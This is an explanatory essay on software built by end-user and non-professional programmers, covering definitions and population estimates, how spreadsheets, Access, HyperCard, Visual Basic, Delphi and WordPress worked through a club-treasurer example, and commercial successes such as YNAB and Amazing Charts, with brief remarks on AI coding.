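# Software built by non-programmers with Excel, Access, Visual Basic, Delphi and WordPress, and what it suggests about AI coding

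## Who counts as an end-user programmer, and how many have there been?

End-user programmers write programs for their own work or purposes and do not set out to supply software to many others. Examples include a teacher who builds a spreadsheet to add up grades and an office manager who makes a small database of the firm's suppliers. From 1979 onward, spreadsheets, desktop databases, visual programming tools and web publishing systems let people with no training in programming build working software. Some of it sold well, and offices relied on much more of it for years. This record is of new interest because AI coding agents, which write and change programs in response to instructions in ordinary language, have given untrained people another way to build software.

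The idea of end-user programming is a little older than the personal computer. Before the 1980s most computing ran on mainframes controlled by company information systems departments, and Burnett and Scaffidi note in *End-User Development* that those departments rarely had enough staff to make all the changes users asked for. *'Programming' by End Users* (1981), from EDP Analyzer, a trade newsletter for data-processing managers, described a shortage of programmers and analysts that was driving up salaries and turnover, and reported on companies that had begun to let other employees do some of the work. At the American Society of Corporate Secretaries, whose headquarters had a staff of 13, the administrator of member services set up the membership files himself with a package called CREATE. At Scholastic, a publisher of classroom magazines, the vice president for market research had been building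 sales reports on a rented time-sharing system since late 1976.

That vice president had earlier run the company's data processing, so he was hardly a beginner. Whether he was an end-user programmer depends on how the term is defined, and writers on the subject have disagreed about that.

### A definition by purpose

Some researchers define end-user programmers by their training, and others by their occupation. Kase (2009), in *Experience Factors and Tool Use in End-User Web Development*, describes them as people who generally have no formal training as programmers and who typically use special-purpose languages, such as those of spreadsheets and databases. Bass, Lewis and colleagues (2009), in *Proceedings of the Workshop on Software Engineering Foundations for End-User Programming*, define an end-user programmer as someone whose main job is something other than programming, such as accounting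 or scientific research, and who writes programs to support that work.

The most useful definition here is based on the program's purpose. *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering* (Ko, Abraham and colleagues, 2011), a long survey of the research, defines end-user programming as programming to get a program's result, primarily for personal use. It defines professional programming as programming to produce code for others. Pay doesn't matter, so a volunteer who writes free software for the public counts as a professional programmer. The language doesn't matter either. A scientist who writes C++ to explore a single data set and never shows anyone the code is an end-user programmer, while an experienced developer who builds a commercial site in plain HTML, the markup language of web pages, is a professional one.

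They define a program just as broadly, as a collection of specifications that a computing device can execute and that may take varying inputs. The varying inputs distinguish a program from a sum done once by hand. A spreadsheet formula qualifies because it will produce a new answer when someone enters next month's figures. The timer setting on a video recorder also qualifies.

Ko and colleagues then treat experience and intent as separate dimensions. A computer science student has little experience but writes code for someone else to use or grade. A professional developer has a lot of experience and also writes for others. The teacher with the grading spreadsheet has little experience and writes for personal use. A veteran developer who writes a few lines to draw a picture of some data while hunting for a bug is also doing end-user programming, provided the picture is only for the developer's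 own use. The two dimensions are somewhat related, since people with more experience tend to plan for other uses of their code even when they write for themselves.

*End-User Software Engineering and Professional End-User Developers* describes scientists who "have no fear of coding" and whose software plays a vital part in their professional work, sometimes after a group has developed it for years. A definition based on skill would exclude these scientists, whereas one based on purpose includes them as long as the software serves their own research.

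Experience still affects whether an author can tell that a program is wrong. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders, people who build software by describing it to an AI and accept the code with little or no reading of it. They fell into three groups: non-coders, novices and professional developers. General awareness of the risks was common across the groups, but the ability to evaluate, debug and verify the code depended on experience. This finding covers only one of the two dimensions, experience, and doesn't show whether a given respondent was making a private shopping list or a booking system for a clinic.

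### When a program stops being private

Ko and colleagues illustrate their main point with an accountant who keeps a spreadsheet at home to track a family loan and shares another at work with other accountants, who use it every year to manage tax preparation. The accountant's skill and the software are the same in both cases.

A wrong formula in the loan sheet would have a fair chance of being noticed, because its only reader knows roughly what the cousin still owes. If nobody noticed, the damage would stay in the family. The author could also leave a column unlabelled and type the interest rate straight into a formula, since the author remembers both. In the tax workbook, these habits could mislead colleagues. A colleague might paste over a formula, enter a date as text, or carry last year's rate into this year's return, and would have no way to find out what the author intended if the author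 was on holiday.

Ko and colleagues therefore argue that the accountant is an end-user programmer only some of the time. The term describes the intent behind a task, not the person doing it. Once an author begins to design for other people, the nature of the activity changes because there are more possible uses to plan for, testing matters more, and there is more room for bugs. Beyond that point the difference is one of degree, with no clear line between a program for five people and one for fifty.

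People often end up writing software for others without deciding to. A program turns out to be useful to more people, and code that was "untested, hacked together, and full of unexercised bugs" suddenly needs proper engineering. Ko and colleagues describe how office workers who automate their own work often find that the program passes to others, because colleagues share it or a manager uses it to define an office procedure. Programs also last longer than their authors expect. Ko and colleagues cite 1999 research in which typical corporate spreadsheets doubled in size and formula content every three years.

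Such a program is still built with the working habits of a private one. Professionals usually have to state what a program should do, because the customer is someone else. People who write for themselves can keep the requirements in their heads and change them without anyone's agreement. In broad terms, Ko and colleagues describe professionals as cautious in testing and systematic in debugging, and end-user programmers as overconfident in testing and opportunistic in debugging. They attribute the difference mainly to priorities, and only perhaps to inexperience. Those priorities seem right for the loan sheet, where an afternoon of testing would be wasted, but skipping the tests is no longer sensible when twenty people file tax returns from the result.

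Definitions based on intent are hard to apply to old programs. Thirty years on, one can often find out who wrote a program and who used it, but seldom what the author intended at the start. The history therefore needs a second term, "non-professional", for someone who had neither training nor a job as a programmer when they began the work. Microsoft's *But I Don’t Want to be a Programmer* uses "non-professional programmers" similarly, for people who program but not as a career.

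The two terms overlap only partly, because end-user programming is a kind of task, while "non-professional" describes a person at a certain time. The developer with the debugging picture is doing end-user programming but is a professional. A shop owner with no training who writes an add-on for websites and offers it to strangers is a non-professional, but the add-on is not end-user programming, because it is for others. Much of the interesting history is about non-professionals who wrote software for others. The words "when they began" are there to include people who started with no training and did well enough to become professionals.

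### Counting them

The best-known estimate comes from the software engineer Barry Boehm. In 1995, in work on estimating software costs, he predicted that the United States would have "55 million performers" of end-user programming by 2005. *The "55M End-User Programmers" Estimate Revisited*, a technical report written by three researchers ten years later, concludes that Boehm's method had estimated the number of people who used computers in businesses, whether or not they programmed.

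In the milder, published version of the critique, *Estimating the Numbers of End Users and End User Programmers*, Scaffidi, Shaw and Myers (2005) object that Boehm used undocumented judgement to estimate the number of programmers from the number of computer users. The two versions also differ on how he handled the spread of computers. According to the report, he assumed constant rates of use, but according to the paper he adjusted for rising rates, again using undocumented judgement. In either account, the 55 million was not a count of people who program. In 2009 Kase still presented Boehm's figure as a forecast of people doing programming-like tasks.

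Scaffidi and colleagues made a new estimate for American workplaces in 2012 by identifying particular groups of computer users and projecting the size of each from federal labour statistics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2003* (2005) gives an actual count for comparison, from a household survey in October 2003.

| Group in the United States | Survey, October 2003 | Projection for 2012 |
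|---|---|---|
| People who use a computer at work | 77 million | 90 million |
| Those who use spreadsheets or databases | about 49 million | over 55 million |
| Those who say that they do programming | about 12.6 million | over 13 million |
| Professional programmers | no separate figure | fewer than 3 million |

The second row also contains the figure 55 million, by coincidence, but here it counts people who use spreadsheets or databases. Scaffidi and colleagues called them only potential end-user programmers. Bass and colleagues later wrote of more than 12 million people who say they program at work and "another 55 million" who use spreadsheets and databases. The word "another" wrongly suggests that the two numbers can be added, when the same person may belong to both groups. Microsoft, drawing on the same line of research, put the number of end-user programmers at 13 million.

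The ratio of amateurs to professionals depends just as much on who is counted. Burnett and Scaffidi write that end users outnumber professional developers by 30 to 1. This matches 90 million computer users against 3 million professionals, so it includes people who only read e-mail at work. Counting only spreadsheet and database users gives a ratio of about 18 to 1. Counting only people who say they program gives about 4 to 1, and some of those people are professionals.

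The number of professional programmers is also uncertain. In The Computer Boys' *How many programmers are there?*, a historian of computing points out that "programmer" is a vague category, that official American counts began only in 1972, and that the government changed its categories and methods in 1983 and 2000. One official series, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* (2026), shows 439,000 full-time "computer programmers" in 2012. The figure of nearly 3 million presumably includes software developers and other related occupations.

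A deeper problem is that the 2003 survey asked "Do you use spreadsheets or databases?" and "Do you do programming?", each with a yes or no answer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics did not ask whether people had written a formula or a query, so the 49 million includes both a clerk who looked up a customer's address in a database and an analyst who built a pricing model. The second question undercounts programmers. Spreadsheet formulas are small programs, as Burnett and Scaffidi explain, but the people who write them may not think of themselves as programming and would then answer no.

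Both questions also concerned only a person's main job. The survey would count the accountant because of the tax workbook, which colleagues share and which has largely ceased to be end-user programming in Ko and colleagues' sense. It would miss the loan sheet at home, which fits their definition perfectly. Asking which tools people use can't establish what they use them for. The researchers recognized part of this problem. *An approach for categorizing end user programmers to guide software engineering research* (2005) says that sorting people by the software they use gives minimal guidance on how to help them program better, and proposes sorting them by how they represent abstractions.

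The number of end-user programmers in American workplaces in 2003 was probably between about 10 million and 49 million. The lower figure is the number of people who said they did programming at work, minus a generous allowance of 3 million for professionals. The upper figure is the number who used a spreadsheet or a database. Adding up counts for single years would not give the number of people who have ever done this kind of programming, and the figures leave out other countries, homes, schools and hobbies. They also don't cover how many programs these people wrote, how many others came to depend on those programs, or how often the programs were wrong.

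### The tools, by date

End-user tools are easier to define than end-user programmers. An end-user tool lets people build software without first learning a conventional programming language. The eight products below fit that definition to varying degrees, since Visual Basic and Delphi users eventually had to write real code, and many professionals used both. Dates refer to first release.

- 1979: VisiCalc, the spreadsheet with which Burnett and Scaffidi begin the history of end-user programming on personal computers
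- about 1980: dBASE II, Ashton-Tate's database for personal computers
- 1985: Excel, Microsoft's spreadsheet, at first for the Macintosh and from 1987 for Windows
- 1987: HyperCard, Apple's system of linked on-screen cards
- 1991: Visual Basic, Microsoft's tool for drawing a program's windows and attaching code to them
- 1992: Access, Microsoft's desktop database
- 1995: Delphi, Borland's visual tool based on the Pascal language
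- 2003: WordPress, free software for publishing websites

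## How did the tools let untrained people build working software?

The tools took over different parts of a programmer's work. To compare them, suppose a club charges each of its forty members $30 a year. Its treasurer, who has never written a program, wants to know who still owes money.

### A column of formulas

In Excel the treasurer types the annual fee, 30, into cell F1, the members' names into column A from row 2 down to row 41, and the amount that each has paid into column B. In C2, next to the first member, goes a formula:

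```
=$F$1-B2
```

Cell C2 now shows what that member owes. The treasurer drags the corner of the cell down to row 41, which copies the formula beside every name, and then types `=SUM(C2:C41)` underneath for the total.

Excel adjusts the B2 reference in each copy, so C3 contains `=$F$1-B3`, C4 contains `=$F$1-B4`, and so on. Microsoft's *Switch between relative, absolute, and mixed references* explains that a plain reference such as B2 is relative. Excel treats it as a position measured from the formula's own cell (here, one cell to the left), so the reference shifts when the formula is copied. The dollar signs in `$F$1` make that reference absolute, so all forty formulas use the one fee in F1.

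A treasurer who leaves out the dollar signs gets the right answer in C2 and wrong answers below it. The formula in C3 becomes `=F2-B3`. F2 is empty and Excel counts an empty cell as zero, so a member who has paid nothing appears to owe nothing. Excel shows no error message because the formula is valid.

If the committee raises the fee to $35, the treasurer changes F1 and the whole column updates. Microsoft's *Excel Recalculation* describes how this works. Excel keeps a dependency tree, a record of which cells depend on which others, and uses it to build a calculation chain, which lists the formula cells in the order to calculate them. When F1 changes, Excel marks every cell that depends on it, directly or indirectly, as "dirty", or needing recalculation. These cells include the forty debts and the total, which depends on F1 only through them. Excel then recalculates the dirty cells in the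 order of the chain. If it reaches a formula whose inputs are not ready, it moves that formula further down. If the treasurer accidentally includes the total's own cell in the sum, Excel detects the loop and displays a warning.

In a conventional language, the programmer has to decide when each calculation runs, and changing the fee does not affect the debts until the program recalculates them. Excel users only have to state how the cells are related, and Excel recalculates the values automatically unless it is in manual mode, which people use when a large workbook has become slow. In that mode, the figures stay the same until someone asks for a recalculation. Microsoft's *Change formula recalculation, iteration, or precision in Excel* warns that in the desktop program the setting affects every open workbook, so someone who switches it on for a slow budget could be reading old figures in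 the membership list.

### Why the grid suited non-programmers

The best-known explanation of the spreadsheet's success comes from Bonnie Nardi and James Miller, two researchers at Hewlett-Packard. *The spreadsheet interface* (Nardi and Miller, 1990) reports on interviews with eleven spreadsheet users in their homes and offices, who also opened their spreadsheets and explained how they had built them. Nardi and Miller concluded that spreadsheets were powerful because they combined a formula language that matched people's tasks with a table that structured their work.

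A beginner could use the spreadsheet's formula language after learning only that a cell holds a value and that a function relates some values to others. The function SUM adds up a column in one step. In a conventional language of the time, the same job needed a loop, a variable to count the turns and another to hold the running total, none of which was part of the user's own problem. Most people in the study normally used fewer than ten functions. Conditions were simple too, because an if-then formula affects only its own cell and doesn't make the program jump to other code. One accountant, given the name Jennifer in the study, had used spreadsheets for about five years and could link them together and write nested conditions, but she had never learned how to repeat an operation over a range of cells. She couldn't have managed without that skill in a traditional language, but she did responsible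 work with spreadsheets.

The table helped people who did not yet know what they wanted. Another user, Jeremy, had to produce business plans for joint ventures with foreign companies. He had programmers available but found it easier to build the spreadsheets himself, because he was discovering which variables mattered as he went along. He would think he had finished, then look at the sheet and notice he had forgotten something. The club's treasurer might similarly realise, halfway down the list, that students pay half price.

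Nardi and Miller thought the biggest advantage was motivation, because after a few hours users had a simple program that worked on a problem they cared about. They objected to treating these users as under-skilled programmers who needed help with programming. The users were accountants or scientists with a job to do, and most had no particular interest in computers. Nardi and Miller concluded that a general programming language was the wrong tool for them, even if it used pictures in place of text or came with examples to modify. They doubted that people who modify someone else's example ever really come to understand it.

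The participants were all active users whom the researchers found through referrals, so the study can explain why spreadsheets worked for people who kept using them, but not how many others gave up. In a companion paper, *Twinkling lights and nested loops*, Nardi and Miller (1991) found that people with different levels of programming skill had worked together on nearly all the spreadsheets in the workplaces they studied. An untrained person could build a simple sheet, but a more expert colleague had often worked on the complicated ones.

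But the design also makes it hard to get an overall sense of how a model works, as the 1990 paper acknowledged, because a spreadsheet's formulas are scattered across its cells. Many of the users had resorted to awkward pencil-and-paper methods of tracing which cell fed which. Jeremy's way of checking, by looking the sheet over, works well for noticing a missing row but much less well for noticing a missing dollar sign, because the grid normally displays the results and not the formulas. Later audits found that mistakes in formulas were common.

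### Two tables and a form

The treasurer's sheet becomes awkward when the club wants to keep several years of fees. Each year needs new columns if the sheet has one row per member, while using one row per fee means a member's e-mail address is repeated in each of that member's rows. Someone then has to correct every copy when the address changes.

Access deals with this by storing each fact once, in separate tables. The Members table has a row for each person, with their number, name and e-mail address. The Fees table has a row for each person's fee in each year, with the amount due and the amount paid. It holds the member's number instead of the name. If Ana Ruiz is member 17, every row in Fees with 17 in that column belongs to her. Microsoft's *Guide to table relationships* calls the number a primary key in the first table, where it is unique, and a foreign key in the second, where it can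 appear many times.

A query brings the two tables back together. The treasurer can build one by picking tables and fields on the screen, and Access produces a statement in SQL, the standard language for querying databases:

```
SELECT Members.FullName, Fees.FeeYear, Fees.AmountDue, Fees.AmountPaid,
       Fees.AmountDue - Fees.AmountPaid AS Owing
FROM Members INNER JOIN Fees ON Members.MemberID = Fees.MemberID
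WHERE Fees.AmountDue > Fees.AmountPaid;
```

The third line matches each fee to the member with the same number, and the last line keeps only the fees that members have not fully paid. If the treasurer has already set up how the tables are related, Access fills in the matching rule.

The last step is to make a form. Microsoft's *Introduction to forms* describes a bound form as one connected directly to a table or query, which people can use to view, enter and edit data. The treasurer binds a form to the query and types 30 into Ana's "paid" box, and Access stores the number in the Fees table. The treasurer has not written any code to fetch, check or save the record. The next time the query runs, Ana's fee is no longer in the list.

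Access could also protect data in a way a spreadsheet could not. When its referential integrity option is on, users can't delete a member who still has rows in Fees, because those rows would then refer to nobody. Another option allows the deletion and removes the related rows too. This is convenient, but a treasurer who uses it to clear out lapsed members also erases the record of what they paid.

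To get these benefits, the treasurer had to plan the tables and keys before entering much data, whereas Jeremy had worked out the structure of his problem by filling in a grid. The treasurer could also get a wrong result by leaving "paid" blank, instead of entering zero, for someone who had not paid. Access can't compare 30 with a blank, so it leaves the row out, and the member who owes the most is missing from the list of people who owe money.

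### Cards, buttons and events

HyperCard organised information as a stack of cards. The club could have one card per member, with fields for the amounts due and paid. The treasurer could add a button and give it a script in HyperTalk, a language designed to resemble English:

```
on mouseUp
  put field "Due" - field "Paid" into field "Owing"
end mouseUp
```

The script runs when the user releases the mouse button over it. Programmers call this an event, and a program that waits for events and responds to them is event-driven. This works well for one member at a time. A total for the whole club is harder because the treasurer must write a loop that goes through every card, which is the kind of work the spreadsheet had made unnecessary.

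HyperCard came free with every Macintosh until 1998. In *The Role of Hypercard in Today's World*, Guzdial repeats a second-hand report that Apple estimated one in three Macintosh users had built something with it, which would mean more than a million people. Many computer scientists looked down on wordy languages like HyperCard's, but Guzdial cites a 1977 experiment in which novices corrected their mistakes ten times faster with a wordier form of the if-then statement.

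Visual Basic brought a similar way of working to Windows. The treasurer starts with an empty window, which Visual Basic calls a form, and drags components onto it from a palette: two text boxes for the amounts, a label for the answer and a button. A double click on the button opens a code window in which Visual Basic has already written the first and last lines of a procedure. The treasurer supplies the line between them:

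```
Sub cmdOwing_Click ()
    lblOwing.Caption = Str$(Val(txtDue.Text) - Val(txtPaid.Text))
End Sub
```

`Val` turns the typed characters into numbers, and `Str$` turns the result back into text for the label. Before Visual Basic, programmers usually wrote Windows programs in C, and they had to create the window and sort through a stream of messages from the operating system to detect a click. According to Thurrott's *Programming Windows*, a program that displayed a greeting took almost 100 lines of C, while a Visual Basic version could have two lines of the user's own code.

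Visual Basic helped less than Excel with calculation. If the treasurer types 1,000 in a text box, the `Val` function stops reading at the comma and returns 1. The program also loses its data when it closes, so in the first version the treasurer had to write code to save records to a file. Database connections came later, and Abort Retry Fail's *History of BASIC, Part 3* dates the link to Access to the third version, in 1993.

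### From a shell for bank tellers to Visual Basic

Alan Cooper, an independent developer who sold his software to publishers, invented Visual Basic's form builder outside Microsoft and meant it for Windows users rather than programmers. He disliked the Windows shell, the part of the system in which people find files and start programs, and began to write a better one. In late 1987 he went on a sales call to Bank of America. According to Lucas's *Something Pretty Right*, a manager there explained that the bank's systems administrators, analysts and tellers all needed to use Windows. No single shell would suit them all, so Cooper decided to make a construction set from which each user could build a personal one.

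In *Why I am called "the Father of Visual Basic"*, Cooper (1996) describes a prototype with a palette of controls, which he called gizmos, that users placed on forms. To connect two gizmos, the user dragged an arrow from an event on one, such as a click, to an action on the other. Cooper showed the prototype to Bill Gates in March 1988, and Microsoft bought it. His team then discarded his 25,000 lines of code and spent 18 months writing a new version called Ruby (unrelated to the later programming language). They delivered it in early 1990, but Microsoft shipped Windows 3.0 without it.

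Gates wanted to join Ruby to BASIC, a language for beginners that Microsoft had sold since its earliest days. In *The Birth of Visual Basic*, Ferguson (2006), who was the project's development lead at Microsoft, describes how his team combined three mismatched parts: a forms engine based on Ruby, a code editor, and a BASIC language engine that colleagues were developing for a database product. They dropped the arrows because diagrams that were manageable for a simple shell became tangled in larger programs. The work took 18 months instead of six. Ferguson estimated that the forms engine ended up as about a third of the product, and that less than half of the engine was recognisable Ruby code. Cooper wrote that Microsoft had plugged its existing QuickBasic into his design, but Ferguson's account of the code is probably more reliable, since he was in charge of it.

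The change of language also changed the intended user. In Cooper's words, Microsoft converted a construction set "for all users of Windows" into a visual language "for professional programmers". Many of the people who adopted it did program for a living. Lucas describes mainframe programmers, whose jobs personal computers threatened, using Visual Basic to move to Windows. Lucas also describes young people writing their first programs on the family computer.

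At its peak, by Lucas's account, Visual Basic had nearly 3.5 million developers worldwide, more than ten times as many as C++. When version 6.0 came out in 1998, people used it for two-thirds of all business programming on Windows PCs, but it lost that position after Microsoft replaced it with a more difficult successor. These figures don't separate professionals from other users, so they can't show how many untrained people built something with Visual Basic. They still seem at odds with Nardi and Miller's 1990 conclusion, because a general language did reach a great many people once it spared them the work of making windows and buttons, although some of them already knew how to program.

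Microsoft also brought the language to spreadsheet users. In 1993 it added Visual Basic for Applications (VBA) to Excel 5.0, and later to the rest of Office. The treasurer could record a macro, a stored series of commands that Excel can replay, and then edit it as code. *Bringing Design to Software* describes macros as giving programming power to the "superuser", someone with a background in finance who could write them for colleagues to use. Nardi and Miller had found the same mixture of skills in offices.

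### A market in components

One of Cooper's ideas survived almost intact. He wanted other companies to be able to add gizmos to the palette without changing the main program. Windows made this possible through dynamic-link libraries (DLLs), files of code that a program can load while it is running. When Ruby started, it sent a query to nearby files. A file that returned the right response was a gizmo, and Ruby requested an icon from it to put in the palette.

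In Visual Basic this became the VBX interface. Testing and documenting it was expensive, and according to Ferguson it kept dropping off the feature list until Gates agreed to delay the release for it. Ferguson says it is the feature people most often credit for the breadth of Visual Basic's success. Companies began selling calendars, charts, data grids and barcode readers as VBX files. A treasurer who wanted to see all forty members in a scrolling table could buy a grid, drag it onto the form and set a few properties.

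Jewell (1996) pointed out in *Borland Delphi 1.0* that people could not make a VBX in Visual Basic itself. Component makers generally used C or C++, so the market let people with little training build on the work of highly trained programmers. Someone could buy a grid component, for example, that would have taken months to write, but then depended on its maker to fix any bugs. Each VBX was also a separate file needed on every computer that ran the finished program.

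### Delphi and the missing files

A Visual Basic program also needed a separate file, the runtime, which interpreted the program line by line as it ran, because Visual Basic did not translate programs into the processor's own instructions. In version 4.0 the runtime took up 721 or 935 kilobytes, depending on the edition, when a floppy disk held 1,440. If it was missing from a user's computer, or was the wrong version, the program did not work. Nick Bradbury, a developer who worked in Visual Basic before writing his own commercial programs, recalls in *Behind the scenes* that the runtime files were "a constant source of problems" even when he was supporting people in the same building.

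Delphi kept the same method of working. The treasurer lays out components on a form, double-clicks the button and fills in a procedure, this time in Pascal:

```
procedure TForm1.OwingButtonClick(Sender: TObject);
begin
  OwingLabel.Caption :=
    FloatToStr(StrToFloat(DueEdit.Text) - StrToFloat(PaidEdit.Text));
end;
```

Delphi then compiles the program, translating all of it into machine instructions before it runs, and builds the components into the same file. Jewell found that Delphi programs ran five to twenty times as fast as Visual Basic ones, depending on the type of program. The smallest Delphi program was about 200 kilobytes, compared with a few for Visual Basic, but it didn't need a separate runtime. Users could also write new components in Delphi itself.

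Speed makes no difference to a program that subtracts one number from another, but the treasurer did benefit from being able to copy a single file to the secretary's computer and have it work. This was true only of simple programs. A program that stored the members in a database would normally use the Borland Database Engine, which someone had to install separately on each machine, and Jewell reports that early developers had trouble with it. Pascal was also stricter than BASIC. Entering 1,000 stops the calculation with an error message because `StrToFloat` does not accept the comma. A beginner may find this more annoying than Visual Basic's lack of an error message, but it keeps the wrong figure out of the accounts.

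### A plugin for the club's website

WordPress runs on a web server. The treasurer can write and publish pages in a browser without knowing a programming language, and can install plugins that other people have written. WordPress helped untrained people mostly in these two ways. Writing a plugin takes some knowledge of PHP, the language WordPress is written in, though not necessarily much.

According to WordPress' *Plugin Basics*, a plugin can be a single PHP file with a comment at the top that gives its name. WordPress looks through its plugins folder for files with such a comment and lists them on a page where the site's owner can switch them on. This one shows members a reminder if they owe money:

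```
<?php
/**
 * Plugin Name: Club Fee Reminder
 */
add_filter( 'the_content', 'club_fee_reminder' );

function club_fee_reminder( $content ) {
    $owing = (float) get_user_meta( get_current_user_id(), 'fee_owing', true );
    if ( $owing > 0 ) {
        $content .= '<p>You owe the club $' . $owing . '.</p>';
    }
    return $content;
}
```

The `add_filter` line attaches the function to a hook, a named point at which WordPress runs added code. This hook, `the_content`, runs just before WordPress displays the text of a page. WordPress passes the text to the function, which checks the logged-in user's account for a debt, adds a sentence if it finds one, and returns the text. The example assumes that other code has already stored the debts. Hooks like this one are called filters, and they let a plugin change content before the reader sees it. The other type, actions, let a plugin do something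 at a given moment, such as send an e-mail when a new member registers.

Hooks let people change how WordPress works without editing its own files, where the next update would overwrite their changes. They also let a few lines affect an entire site. If this plugin's function lacks the line `return $content;`, it returns nothing, and the text disappears from every page that uses the hook. Several plugins can attach to the same hook. The handbook warns that it can be difficult to see how changing one plugin will affect the others, and it recommends frequent testing.

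### Testing, versions, sharing and security

That advice left the testing to the plugin's author, as the other tools did. Excel rejects a badly formed formula and Access rejects a fee that belongs to nobody, but neither program can check whether a calculation is the one the treasurer intended. Ferguson recalls that Microsoft's testers ran close to 95 percent of Visual Basic's own code, partly by writing tests in Visual Basic. Buyers got tools for pausing a program and inspecting it, but nothing prompted them to write tests. A treasurer who had clicked the button once, with 30 in one box and 0 in the other, had no particular reason to enter 1,000.

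Users also had to keep track of versions by hand. Saving a workbook overwrote the previous version, so anyone who wanted to keep it had to make a copy. Each time the author of a Visual Basic or Delphi program corrected it, the new version had to be distributed on disks and installed again, and some people would keep using the old one. An Access database starts out with its tables, queries and forms in one file, so a treasurer can't simply send out an improved form without sending a second copy of the data. Microsoft's *Split an Access database* recommends dividing a shared database into one file for the tables, which stays on the network, and another for the forms and queries, which each person keeps. The treasurer still has to distribute every new version of the forms, and Microsoft suggests using e-mail, a network folder or a USB drive.

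Splitting the file also makes it safer for several people to work at once. Microsoft's *Ways to share an Access desktop database* explains that a single shared file can become less reliable when several people change data at the same time. In a split database, a crash usually damages only one person's copy of the forms. Current versions of Excel let people edit a workbook together if they keep it in Microsoft's online storage, but Microsoft advises against opening an Access database from there because the system may create several conflicting copies. For a club that outgrows these arrangements, or the two-gigabyte limit on an Access file, Microsoft recommends a database server, which normally needs someone with skills the club had not needed with Access.

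The tools protected data least where they made it easiest to share. Everyone who uses a single shared Access file has a full copy of it, so they can take the names and debts of all the members. Older versions of Access let the owner set different permissions for different people, but Microsoft's *What happened to user-level security?* confirms that the newer file formats do not support this. WordPress provides accounts and passwords, but whoever writes a plugin has to use them. In the fee reminder, only the call to `get_current_user_id()` stops members from seeing each other's debts. If the treasurer had written a simpler plugin that printed the full list of debtors on a public page, anyone on the internet could have read it.

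## Which successful products did people outside the profession build?

Most people who build a spreadsheet or a small database never offer it to strangers. A few have, and some of their products stayed on sale for decades. In most of the best-known cases, a professional programmer also worked on the product, often before most of the sales were made.

### Selling a spreadsheet

In 2003 Jesse Mecham and his wife Julie were students with very little money, and they planned their spending on a spreadsheet. They needed another $350 a month for rent, so Mecham asked Julie whether he could sell the spreadsheet. She said no, but suggested the name "You Need A Budget". According to YNAB, the company that grew out of the spreadsheet and took its initials, he began selling the Excel file through a website in September 2004. It didn't work on the first buyer's Mac, and Mecham had to refund the money.

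Mecham built the spreadsheet as a side project while training as an accountant. In 2005, during an internship at the accounting firm KPMG, he rewrote the website's sales text to set out four rules for managing money. Profits rose from $38.10 to $1,540.15, though the company doesn't say what period either figure covers. Mecham recalls in Utah Business that he nearly gave up in the early years because the numbers didn't add up. He also came to think that the rules he had built into the spreadsheet mattered more than the spreadsheet itself.

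In February 2006 Taylor Brown, who could program, e-mailed Mecham offering a way to import bank transactions into the spreadsheet. Mecham asked whether Brown could make standalone software instead. Brown joined as a contractor, and the two built YNAB Pro by e-mail and telephone without having met. It went on sale that November at $39.95, twice the spreadsheet's August price of $19.95, and sales quadrupled. That means either four times as many copies and about eight times the revenue, or twice as many copies and four times the revenue. Until then, Mecham's spreadsheet had been the whole business for 26 months. By its twentieth anniversary in 2024 the company counted 1,682,462 customers, and presumably nearly all of them had bought software that Mecham did not write.

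Tim Berry sold spreadsheets for much longer and did much worse. He had been a journalist for ten years, had an MBA from Stanford, and earned his living by writing business plans for other companies. Berry (2016) recounts in *How did Tim Berry grow Palo Alto software?* that he published his first business-plan templates in 1984 to accompany a book, then remade them in 1988 as Business Plan Toolkit. He wrote all the macros and documentation. His consulting fees kept the product going, but "the template products never made it," he writes. In 1992 three people who each owned one per cent of the company gave up their shares as worthless. By 1994 shops were sending back a quarter of a million dollars' worth of unsold stock, and Berry had three mortgages and $65,000 of credit card debt.

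Berry then dropped the templates and hired a local firm of three programmers to build a Windows program in Visual Basic. They bought an Excel-compatible spreadsheet component and built a complete interface around it, so a customer could write the text of a plan, work out the figures and print the result in one program. Berry wrote about a third of the code. He couldn't afford to pay the programmers in full, so they accepted a low monthly fee for a year and a percentage of future revenue. Business Plan Pro came out in 1995, and by 2000 Berry's company was taking in more than $5 million a year.

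Berry mentions no training in programming, but he knew the software business. According to Palo Alto Software's *History*, he wrote the original business plan for Borland, the company that later released Delphi, and sat on its founding board. His share in Borland paid off in 1986 and gave the family some money during the lean years. Someone with the same templates but without that money might well have stopped before 1994.

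Unlike the previous two products, RealData's software sold well as a spreadsheet. In 1980 Frank Gallinelli, who had been a sales manager for commercial property, wanted to find a fair price for a building in Connecticut. He used SuperCalc, an early spreadsheet program, to reproduce an analysis he already knew how to do on paper. Colleagues saw it and asked for copies. RealData's *About Us* dates the first commercial version to 1982 and says its much-revised successor is still the company's bestseller. SourceForge, a software directory, lists the company's products as Excel-based, so they have apparently remained spreadsheets for more than forty years.

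Gallinelli's customers seem to have used the software without much trouble. In an interview for Motivated Sellers' *How a Simple Analysis Became One of the Most Influential Tools*, he remembers that they called to ask why their rate of return was so high or so low, rather than to report technical problems. He began writing articles to explain the analysis, and later wrote a book that sold 180,000 copies. A spreadsheet may suit property investors better than households because investors already work with spreadsheets, while a family with a budget wants its bank transactions entered automatically. However, RealData publishes no sales figures, and a small firm can last a long time on low sales.

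### Doctors who wrote their own record systems

Jonathan Bertman, a family doctor in Rhode Island, is the clearest case of an untrained programmer whose own code sold. He had worked in a practice where the electronic record system needed so many clicks that all seven doctors typed everything into a box for miscellaneous text. He opened his own practice in 2001 and found the other systems on the market expensive and hard to learn. HCPLive's *EHR Trailblazers*, a set of profiles of doctors who founded software companies, reports that he learned Visual Basic and within six months had a simple program that kept his most common phrases as templates, saved his notes to a database and brought them back when the patient returned.

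Bertman put the program online under the name Amazing Charts, and at first nobody responded. He kept improving it for his own use and let people try it free. A few doctors liked it, one of them gave an interview to a medical newspaper, and readers began to buy. By about 2009, when Providence Business News interviewed him for *Five Questions With*, more than 3,000 practices had bought it at $995 per doctor, and the company had 17 employees. In that interview, he complained that programmers, not physicians, had clearly designed the competing systems. A brochure from Amazing Charts (2021) still tells doctors that a physician built and coded the software.

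HCPLive's profile, from about 2008, also reports that Bertman considered the program about 75 per cent complete. Some 70 practices a month were buying the program, although billing was unfinished. He said that feedback came directly to him and that he adjusted the program himself, so if professional programmers ever took over, they did so late. Amazing Charts' *AC History* records that Harris Healthcare, a software group, acquired the company in 2017.

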